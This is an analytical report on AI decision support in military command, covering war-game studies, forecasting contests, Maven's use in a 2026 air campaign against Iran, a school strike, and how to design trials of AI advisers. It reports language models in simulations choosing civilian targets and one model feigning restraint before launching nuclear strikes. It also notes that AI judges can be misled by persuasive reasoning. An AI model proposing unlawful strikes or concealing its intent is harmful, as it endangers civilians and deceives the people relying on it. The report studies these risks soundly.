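Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models obeyed the law of war's ban on attacking civilian objects, a standard that does not depend on who wins. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as the crises went on.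 These are old models without the safeguards of a real headquarters, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, because an army can check whether an AI adviser proposes illegal strikes without agreeing on what good strategy is.

Apart from that legal check, these studies mostly measure a model's tendencies and don't show whether it understands the enemy. They show which outcomes the model favors when a government has to trade territory against the risk of catastrophe. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, that choice is a question of judgment, and it has no correct answer. Tendencies matter in an adviser because a model that readily suggests nuclear threats will suggest them to people who might not have considered them.

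Payne's data do include one measure of understanding. The models had to predict each other's next move, and those predictions, unlike the models' own choices, had a right answer. On a scale that runs up to 1,000, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models faced different opponents, so the averages are not a fair way to rank them.

### Forecasting contests

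Forecasting contests apply the same kind of test to real events. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cup each season with about fifty questions. Scott Alexander's July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives as typical examples who will win Nepal's elections and whether the United States will attack Iran. When the post appeared, humans held the top two places in the latest completed cup, and an AI from the company Preseen was third. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the cup before.

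Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, so the winner may not be the best forecaster. Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
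| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, this kind of score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points is like the professionals giving the correct outcome 73 percent and the bots giving it 60 percent. A gap of 0.26 points is like 60.2 percent against 60 percent.

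The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Either team could be somewhat better, but the result rules out a gap like the one in 2025. People still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked every person and bot separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen and so has an interest in the answer.

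Since these bots tied with the world's best forecasters, they would probably beat most staff officers on the same questions. Nobody has tested this directly, and an intelligence officer with secret reports might do better than the bots. However, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a headquarters could not expect the same results from whatever model it happened to have.

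### What a good forecaster gives a commander

Many of the worst strategic errors in history were bad forecasts. Saddam Hussein misjudged how Iran's government and people would behave in 1980, and Japan made the same kind of mistake about the United States in 1941. Forecasting contests use similar questions.

Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster can answer at once, so a staff could ask about every assumption in a plan. Suppose a plan depends on ten assumptions, such as an ally opening its ports and a bridge staying intact, and each is 90 percent likely to hold. If they are independent, all ten will hold only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Planners who check each assumption separately may find every one reasonable and not notice that at least one will probably fail.

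Any lead in forecasting may be short, because Alexander puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized systems.

### When the enemy reacts

Forecasting contests mostly use questions about events that the forecasters cannot influence. A commander acts on a forecast, and the enemy may respond to that action. Suppose an enemy can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and the defender has one reserve. An attack succeeds 20 percent of the time where the reserve is waiting and 80 percent where it isn't. A forecaster correctly gives the north a 70 percent chance, so the commander sends the reserve there. If the enemy doesn't find out, the attack succeeds 38 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8). If the enemy sees the reserve move and goes south in response, the forecast no longer holds and the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time.

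An enemy can also behave predictably until a crucial moment. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for many turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini warned that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. A record of good forecasts against an opponent is therefore weaker evidence if the opponent knows about the record and can choose when to change its behavior.

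A commander most needs to know how each choice would change the result. Alexander distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which give the likelihood of one event if another happens. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted believe AI has improved since then but is still behind the top superforecasters.

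Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a commander who reads it as advice. Suppose signs of an attack on a bridge appear in 20 percent of weeks. The commander reinforces the bridge in 80 percent of those weeks and in 10 percent of quiet ones. The chances of an attack are:

| | Bridge not reinforced | Bridge reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with signs of an attack | 50% | 30% |
| Quiet weeks | 5% | 3% |
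| All weeks together | 7% | 21% |

Suppose that reinforcing a bridge always cuts the chance of an attack by two fifths, but the commander mostly reinforces it when an attack is already likely. A forecaster who knows only whether the bridge has been reinforced will correctly say that an attack is three times as likely if it has. A forecasting contest would reward that forecast, even though it makes reinforcing the bridge look like a mistake when it is the right decision.

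The remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each set of circumstances, as in the first two rows. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

Strategic judgment is hard to test because no one can rerun history with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building civilizations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Forecasts about the game have right answers, as in a forecasting contest, and concern the effects of a choice, as in a war game. But the game's rules never change, so a good result may not carry over to real wars.

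### Questions nobody asks

Contests provide little evidence of how well AI forecasts rare disasters. A commander may care a great deal whether the chance of a surprise attack this year is 1 percent or 3 percent. In a contest with fifty such questions per season, an average of one event would occur every two seasons if 1 percent is right, and three if 3 percent is right. It would take many seasons to tell these apart reliably, and organizers prefer questions with less predictable outcomes.

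Forecasting skill also varies by subject. Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Forecasters who do well on elections could similarly underestimate how fast an enemy's new weapons will improve.

In every contest, someone other than the contestants chooses the questions. Israeli commanders in 2023 could have got a useful answer if they had asked how likely Hamas was to send hundreds of gunmen across the border that year. But commanders who regard a scenario as imaginary are unlikely to ask for its probability, and even a forecaster with a perfect record would not have helped them unless someone had asked.

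AI could propose questions as well as answer them, and it could produce hundreds overnight. The hard part would then be choosing which ones deserve attention. The contests don't score the ability to find important questions, and the July 2025 exercise with the Chinese cyberattack is one of the few cases in which anyone has recorded how well an AI system did this. A current model would probably propose questions about Taiwan. It is much harder to know whether it would propose the question that matters in the next war, because nobody yet knows what it is.

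## What AI systems in use at headquarters and in war have shown

The US military tried AI decision support in exercises for several years and has used it in a large war, against Iran, since February 2026. Israel and Ukraine have also used such systems in war. These wars involve a real enemy fighting to survive, which war games lack. Most of the published evidence is about how many targets a headquarters can handle and how fast. Much less of it is about whether commanders chose better aims or planned better campaigns.

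### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts reports from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition software draws boxes around possible targets, and the system ranks the units that could strike them. An officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies says in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the software company Palantir integrates the system, and that language models let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

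The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, first tried the system in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. The corps then worked in 90-day rounds, in which developers changed the software and soldiers tried it in an exercise. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, which is a good sign because people with automation bias would have kept trusting them.

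By 2022 the Maven Smart System was central to the corps' targeting. It had more than 20,000 users across the military in 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). These numbers show that commands want the software, but they don't measure the decisions people make with it.

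The system spread even though its image recognition was less accurate than people. Maven was about 60 percent accurate overall and below 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited. The software has probably improved since then. Even at 60 percent it could be useful, because analysts cannot look at every picture. Suppose 100 tanks appear in a day's pictures, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the pictures. They would find about 8 tanks, while software that examined every picture would find about 60, along with some false alarms that people would have to weed out.

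### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that roughly 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history, and it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members." The comparison comes from Probasco's study, which drew on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and on one exercise that the researchers watched.

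The 2,000 probably includes many people who did other work. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, lists 1,966 people on the staff of the whole air operations center on March 21, 2003. The center managed 41,404 flights in 30 days, including refueling, rescue and transport. Only 156 missions, about five a day, went after the most urgent targets, and another 686 went after other targets that came up at short notice. If the 2,000 is the whole center, the comparison is between one cell and an organization that ran an entire air war. If 200 of those people had handled the urgent targets, the reduction in staff would be ten to one instead of a hundred to one, which would still be impressive.

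The figure of 20 may also be too low, because it counts only the people in the cell. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco published no counts of targets found, missed or wrongly chosen, so outsiders cannot check what "matched" means. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which do not jam radios or hide among civilians as an enemy might.

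Even if the result is accurate, it shows only that the corps matched the 2003 cell's performance with fewer people, not that it picked better targets.

### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the American operation, Epic Fury, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, said AI tools turned processes that had taken hours or days into seconds. He also said people would always make the final decision to shoot. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Anthropic's model Claude provided an additional reasoning layer.

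RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* judges that the United States had never carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Such comparisons depend on what counts as a target. By the Air Force's figures, aircraft struck 19,898 aim points over Iraq in 30 days in 2003, or about 660 a day. The average over Iran was about 340 targets a day. But one target can have several aim points, and most of those in Iraq were in strikes on enemy forces in the field, which need less planning than strikes on buildings. Without these, the 2003 figure is about 140 a day. The rate over Iran was high, but these figures don't support a tenfold increase across the whole campaign.

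The pace also depended on much more than software. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* points to decades of investment in equipment and skilled people. Nobody knows how many targets the same force would have struck without Maven.

The clearest reported benefit was in warning aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence about threats into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He credits the tool with saving many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He gave no count, but the claim is plausible because a warning about a missile launcher is of little use if it arrives after the aircraft has flown over it.

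AI also helped to spread a false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced with AI, that circulated that spring. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began making plans in response. Faster sharing made this error more dangerous, because it can also carry false reports to every headquarters quickly.

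### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the account that follows relies on what officials told journalists.

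The United States had listed the site as a naval facility years earlier. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and wrote a note, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, nobody saw it. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, explains that the note was in a system not linked to the main intelligence database. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field.

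Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of this kind of mistake, in which people check less because they believe the software has already cross-checked everything. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the platform for preparing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency." Both accounts could be true if different people used different parts of the system. They would call for different remedies, since adding alerts would not help if officials ignored them.

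Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that the classification was wrong before any AI used it, and that a reviewer who did not compare old and new satellite pictures had little reason to doubt it. This is a good argument against the idea that an algorithm mistook a school for a base. The pace of the campaign may still have contributed, because officials with fewer targets to approve would have had more time to recheck each one. A high rate of strikes also leads to more errors. If 99.9 percent of the entries on a target list were correct, 13,000 strikes would still hit 13 wrong places.

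Software could have helped at Minab. Image recognition can compare pictures of the same building from different years in bulk, and a connected database would have shown the analyst's note to whoever reviewed the target. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined an earlier use of Maven, in American strikes in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. More strikes or looser rules could also cause such a rise, so the study doesn't show that the software caused it.

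### Whether faster targeting served the war's aims

Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a newspaper account that credited Maven and Claude with reducing Iran's ability to strike back. If that account is right, speed contributed directly to one of the war's aims.

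Nearly nine months after it began, however, the war was still going on. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, but O'Connor reports that Iran, now led by his son, was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) describes how Iran used cheap drones and missiles against economically vital targets to make the war more costly for its enemies. A country can still do this after losing thousands of military sites, as long as it keeps enough launchers.

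By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted." A headquarters that measures its work by targets struck would count an empty list as a success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He does not blame the software, because it supplied the targets its users asked for.

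American forces had a similar experience in Iraq in 2003, without Maven. The Air Force's summary of the campaign includes "a stable Iraq" in the first of the war's political objectives. The air campaign was fast and efficient, and Saddam's government fell within weeks, but faster strikes could not have made up for the poor planning of the occupation.

The result is not evidence that AI improved the choice of aims, but none of this shows that AI made the strategy worse either. Perhaps no campaign plan would have reopened the strait with acceptable losses, and the war might have gone worse with slower targeting.

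### Two proposals for use beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's two case studies, on artillery ammunition and air strikes, are still proposals, so their savings are estimates.

The ammunition proposal follows from Maven's success, because guns that receive targets faster also use up their shells faster. Maven already holds the list of planned targets, but developers would have to add reliable figures for each unit's stocks, the position and condition of trucks and supply points, and a current map of usable roads and the threats along them. The Army is already working on digital stock reports and route maps. With this data, software could produce in minutes a delivery plan that now takes staffs many hours, and planners could review and improve it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for a saving on the scale of 20 people doing the work of 2,000, but they don't calculate one.

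They give more detail on air strikes. Times in the next table are counted back from the start of the day's flying, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Hours before flying | What software could save | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Not part of the proposal | Decide what the air campaign is for |
| Choose targets | 60 to 36 | Work spent keeping spreadsheets and slides consistent | Choose and rank the targets |
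| Match weapons, aircraft and crews to targets | 48 to 18 | Calls to squadrons about what is available; most of the 12 to 18 hours of scheduling | Choose weapons, plan missions and review the schedule |
| Write and send the orders | 18 to 12 | Most of the six hours | Check and approve |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't estimate the cycle's new total length. If scheduling took three hours and writing the orders took one, the cycle would take 52 to 58 hours instead of 72, provided nothing else delayed it. A bigger reduction would require choosing targets faster, which they expect but don't estimate in hours. The scheduling time comes from a 2005 Air Force dissertation, though they find that the process has changed little since. The Air Force's DASH trials, in which software drafted full plans in under a minute, make the estimate for scheduling more believable.

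Being able to change targets late may matter more than the hours saved. The target list is now fixed 36 hours before flying, because a late addition takes aircraft from other missions, which then need new tankers, escorts and timings. Staffs rarely have time to work through all these effects. One of the two researchers saw how much this frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Delivery companies constantly rework their schedules as new parcels arrive, and the same methods could show a commander how each late change would affect other missions.

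The companies can do this because they have current data on their vehicles, warehouses and workers. Suppose a target needs four missiles of a certain type, and a squadron has two free pilots and two jets that can carry two missiles each. The software also needs data on whether both pilots are qualified to fire that missile, which may be in a file at the squadron. Until someone calls to ask, even a perfect scheduling program could assign the mission to pilots who aren't qualified to fly it.

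Units often treat such records as their own paperwork. They worry that outsiders will misread the data or find mistakes in it, and secrecy rules also limit sharing. The Pentagon called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and the defense secretary ordered it again in January 2026. In between, the military became much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own forces, but made little progress on stocks, trucks and crew qualifications. At the September conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, acknowledged that the department was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data. Better software would not solve this problem, because commanders have to make units share their records and keep them accurate.

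### Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Delta gives Ukrainian forces a shared digital picture of the battlefield, so it mainly changes who can see a report and how soon. Israel's Gospel and Lavender combine intelligence to recommend targets. Gospel mainly suggests buildings, while Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. Their documented effect is on the supply of targets, much like Maven's in Iran.

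None of the three provides good public evidence about choosing campaigns. An army can be very good at finding targets and still be wrong about what its enemy intends. Israel had been using AI to help find targets before October 2023, yet its commanders misjudged whether Hamas would attack.

Conditions in Ukraine also limit automatic target recognition. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that it finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Delta can still be valuable, since its shared map can include what soldiers and drone pilots have seen themselves.

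### Does speed lead to better decisions?

Supporters of these systems can reply that speed and quality are hard to separate, because some decisions are only worth making quickly. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 15 minutes, a headquarters that needs 20 cannot make a good decision about it, however wise its officers are. Conley's warnings to aircrews are the best example from Iran of such a gain in military effectiveness.

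Faster planning also lets commanders decide later, with fresher information. Suppose 5 percent of an army's planned targets change each day because the enemy moves or priorities shift. If the staff lock the target list 36 hours before takeoff, about 7 percent of it will be out of date by then (1 − 0.95^1.5 ≈ 0.07). If software let them lock it 12 hours before takeoff, about 2.5 percent would be out of date. Locking the list later would not have saved the school at Minab, because the record there was at least seven years out of date.

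The argument that software frees staff for analysis is also plausible. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that rate, a staff of 100 working ten hours a day would spend 970 hours gathering data and 30 analyzing it. If software cut the gathering by nine tenths, to 97 hours, the same staff would have 903 hours for analysis, about 30 times as many as before. But the commander could instead cut the staff to 13 people and still get the original 30 hours of analysis, so the software leads to more analysis only if the commander keeps enough of the staff.

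The XVIII Airborne Corps' figure of 20 people is closer to the second case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count pressure for further cuts in time and staff among the risks of AI decision support, partly because a small staff copes badly if the software fails. The supply of software can also fail. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A senior official admitted that the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily switch to others.

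A staff can use the time AI saves to find more targets, but this time improves strategy only if some of it goes to questions such as how Iran would respond if it lost most of its navy, or what would persuade it to let tankers through. Public accounts of the war describe in detail how Maven found and ranked targets, but contain little about whether anyone spent the time it saved on such questions.

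## How to detect an advantage in judgment

An army has an advantage in judgment if it makes better decisions than its opponent would with the same forces and information. Judgment here has its everyday sense, which includes good forecasting. This advantage is hard to detect. Analysts can count a rival's tanks from satellite images before a war, but they can judge its decisions only by their results, which also depend on luck and weapons. A commander who attacks at the right place may still lose because fog grounds the aircraft.

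An army can separate the effects of judgment from those of luck and weapons by running experiments in which many staffs fight the same battle, some with AI decision support and some without.

### A test an army could run on itself

The best precedent tested a data link, not AI. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) analyzes more than 12,000 sorties of mock air combat that the US Air Force flew in the mid-1990s. Some F-15 fighters had only voice radio, while others also had Link 16, which shows the aircraft that friendly radars have detected on a screen in every cockpit. The F-15s were otherwise the same, and their opponents' capability stayed constant. With Link 16, the loss-exchange ratio rose from 3.10 to 8.11 by day and from 3.62 to 9.40 by night, an improvement of about 2.6 times in both cases.

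The trial is strong evidence that the link helped, but it does not show why. RAND's explanation relies on interviews with a few pilots, who said they had more time to decide because they no longer had to build a picture of the battle in their heads from radio calls. A trial of an AI system that both shares information and gives advice would leave the same doubt. An army could settle it by adding a group of staffs who get the shared picture without the advice. If staffs with both do better than staffs with only the picture, the advice is helping.

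A test for headquarters could follow these steps:

1. Train all the staffs on the system, including those who will work without it.
2. Draw lots to decide who gets it. A general who chose would probably give it to the ablest or keenest staff.
3. Give both sides the same forces, or have staffs play each scenario from both sides.
4. Write down before the first game what counts as winning and how analysts will compare the groups.
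5. Use judges and opponents who do not know which staffs have the system.

*A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008) describes a simpler design in which soldiers look for targets with their old sensors one day and with new ones the next. Practice alone could explain some of the improvement, as in the first DASH trial. Kass sets four requirements for a valid experiment: the soldiers can use the new tool, the experiment can detect a change, it can isolate the cause, and the result applies to real operations. No single experiment can fully meet all four. A computer simulation can repeat the same battle under identical conditions, which makes causes easy to isolate, but its assumptions may be wrong. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found that, apart from those built on physics, few models of tactics or campaigns had ever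 been adequately validated. Field exercises are more realistic, but armies seldom repeat them. An army would therefore do best to run many cheap simulations first and then check the main findings in a few exercises with real troops.

The Army's training centers would suit those exercises because brigades already go there to fight mock battles. A Modern War Institute article describes a brigade staff that used AI throughout its time at the center in Louisiana and produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each. If the Army had chosen at random which brigades could use the tools, it could have compared how battles went for brigades with and without them.

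Researchers have run a small version of this test with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves at the same time. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned Cicero, an AI that plays the game, into an adviser. Each turn, players were randomly assigned to get suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Over 12 games and 1,070 turns, players did slightly worse when they had no advice. Randomizing every turn gives far more comparisons than randomizing once per game. But good advice in one turn may still help a player in the next, when they have none, which would make the advice look less useful than it is.

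How people respond to working without AI can also bias a trial. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI, randomly allowed or barred AI on each task that programmers submitted to an experiment. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks it underestimated the time saved. Officers cannot refuse work so easily, but a staff without its usual software may make less effort or use the software in secret. In a few years, few staffs may still be practised at planning without AI. A trial would then exaggerate what the software adds to a well-trained staff, so armies have a reason to run such tests soon.

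### Umpires and judges

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much a war game's outcomes depend on its umpire by having AI umpires rule again on 378 actions from nine games, with the same dice rolls. Running the same umpire twice changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when a rulebook set the odds and the umpire could only adjust them, and 14 to 16 percent when the umpire set the odds freely.

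Inconsistent umpires make a real advantage harder to detect. Suppose two rulings on who won a game disagree 15 percent of the time because each is independently wrong in about 8 percent of games. A true rise in the win rate from 50 to 60 percent would then look like a rise to about 58 percent, and the army would need about 40 percent more games to detect it. Epstein's figures are for single actions, so the error for whole games could be larger or smaller, but they are still a good reason to write firm rules before the first game.

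Judges who score plans may recognize an AI's writing style, so clerks would have to put every plan into the same format and wording. Opponents may recognize an AI too. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Diplomacy players could usually tell which of the others were the AI Cicero, and that those who had faced it before were better at this. Organizers can afterwards ask judges and opponents to guess which staffs had the system. If many more than half of the guesses are right, people knew, and their scores may reflect their opinion of AI.

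AI judges would be cheaper, but they have weaknesses of their own. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which verdicts changed when the scoring guide was reworded without changing its meaning. In another test it cites, rewriting an AI agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the false positive rate by up to 90 percent. An AI judge could therefore give a bad plan high marks because its reasoning is persuasive.

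Judges also need a standard that allows AI-supported work to score higher than human work. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the US Army's staff college between 14 students working mostly by hand and two students with AI agents. The paper rated the AI team's briefing at 60 percent, where 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product. This scale cannot detect an advantage, because a better analysis would lose marks for differing from the human one.

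### What to measure

The win rate is the simplest measure, and it works best when the two sides are evenly matched. If the side with more tanks wins 95 percent of the time whatever its staff does, better advice can hardly change the win rate. Organizers can avoid this by adjusting the forces until staffs without the system win about half their games.

The loss-exchange ratio is more informative than the win rate because it distinguishes a narrow victory from a crushing one. But a staff can protect its ratio by refusing every risky attack, including the one its orders require, so analysts should read the two measures together.

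Organizers can measure how long a staff takes to notice a failing plan by making one of the plan's assumptions false at a set time, for instance by having an ally close a port. They should start timing when the first report of the change reaches the staff. They should record both when someone notices the problem and when the staff changes the plan, since the team in the Army War College game saw the flaw in its AI's plan and still kept to it. In some games nothing should go wrong, because otherwise a staff that abandons every plan at the first bad report would get the best score.

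Staffs can also log forecasts as probabilities during a game. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the staff gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Suppose a staff logs four forecasts:

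| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy crosses the river by noon | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Bridge is still usable tonight | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Fuel arrives on time | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Enemy commits its reserve today | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.98, so the Brier score is 0.98/4 = 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. Three forecasts were good, but the confident mistake about the bridge made the average much worse. If the staff had given the bridge 60 percent, the score would have been about 0.13.

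The Brier score rewards a staff for reporting the probability it believes. If a staff believes an event has probability p and reports f, its expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p. But a staff can still score well by choosing easy questions. If an enemy attacks in one month out of 200, a staff that says "no attack" every month scores 0.005, close to the perfect score of 0, without ever warning of an attack. Organizers should therefore give all the staffs the same questions and compare their scores.

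The questions must also be precise enough that a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Probasco and colleagues recall the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire. The prophecy would have come true whichever side lost, so scoring it would not have measured the oracle's judgment.

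### How many games it takes

Two choices fix the size of a trial, besides the gain it is looking for. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80 percent, is the chance of detecting a difference that is real. If staffs without the system win a share p₁ of their games and staffs with it win p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of games each group needs is about

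n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. For a rise in the win rate from 50 to 60 percent:

n = (1.379 + 0.589)² / 0.10² ≈ 390

For a rise from 50 to 80 percent:

n = (1.322 + 0.539)² / 0.30² ≈ 40

A few dozen games per group could reveal a huge advantage, but detecting a modest one takes about 780 games in all, or 390 per group. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent would take about 1,560 games per group. If a training center hosted ten brigades a year and each fought one battle, 780 games would take 78 years.

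Small trials can miss a real advantage, and they can also mislead. Suppose a system raises the win rate from 50 to 60 percent, and an army runs ten games with it and ten without. About a quarter of the time, the staffs with the system will win fewer games than the staffs without it. They would have to win at least four more games for the difference to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the system's favor would put the gain at 40 points or more, when the true gain is 10.

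Published comparisons are often smaller still. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) describes three teams that each used a different planning method, two of which involved AI. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compares one game played with AI-enabled vehicles and one played without. Such trials can show what is awkward about a tool, but one team or game per method is too few to separate the method's effect from luck or the team's skill.

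Cicero shows what a large advantage looks like. It won 20 of 24 Diplomacy games that included people, with copies of Cicero filling every seat that people did not take, about four of the seven on average. If all the players had been equally good, a copy of Cicero would still have won about 14 games, and the chance of 20 or more wins would have been roughly 1 percent. So 24 games were enough to show that Cicero was better.

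The formula is valid only if games are independent, but a strong staff tends to win repeatedly. If each staff plays ten games and the results of the same staff correlate at 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,090 games per group. An army can avoid much of this increase by having every staff play half its games with the system and half without, in random order, so that analysts compare each staff with itself.

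Measures more detailed than a win or a loss, such as the loss-exchange ratio, can also reduce the number of games needed to detect an advantage. If the natural logarithm of that ratio has a standard deviation of 1 from game to game, detecting a doubling of the ratio would take about 33 games per group, and detecting a gain as large as Link 16's would take about 17. Detecting a 20 percent improvement would still take about 470 games per group.

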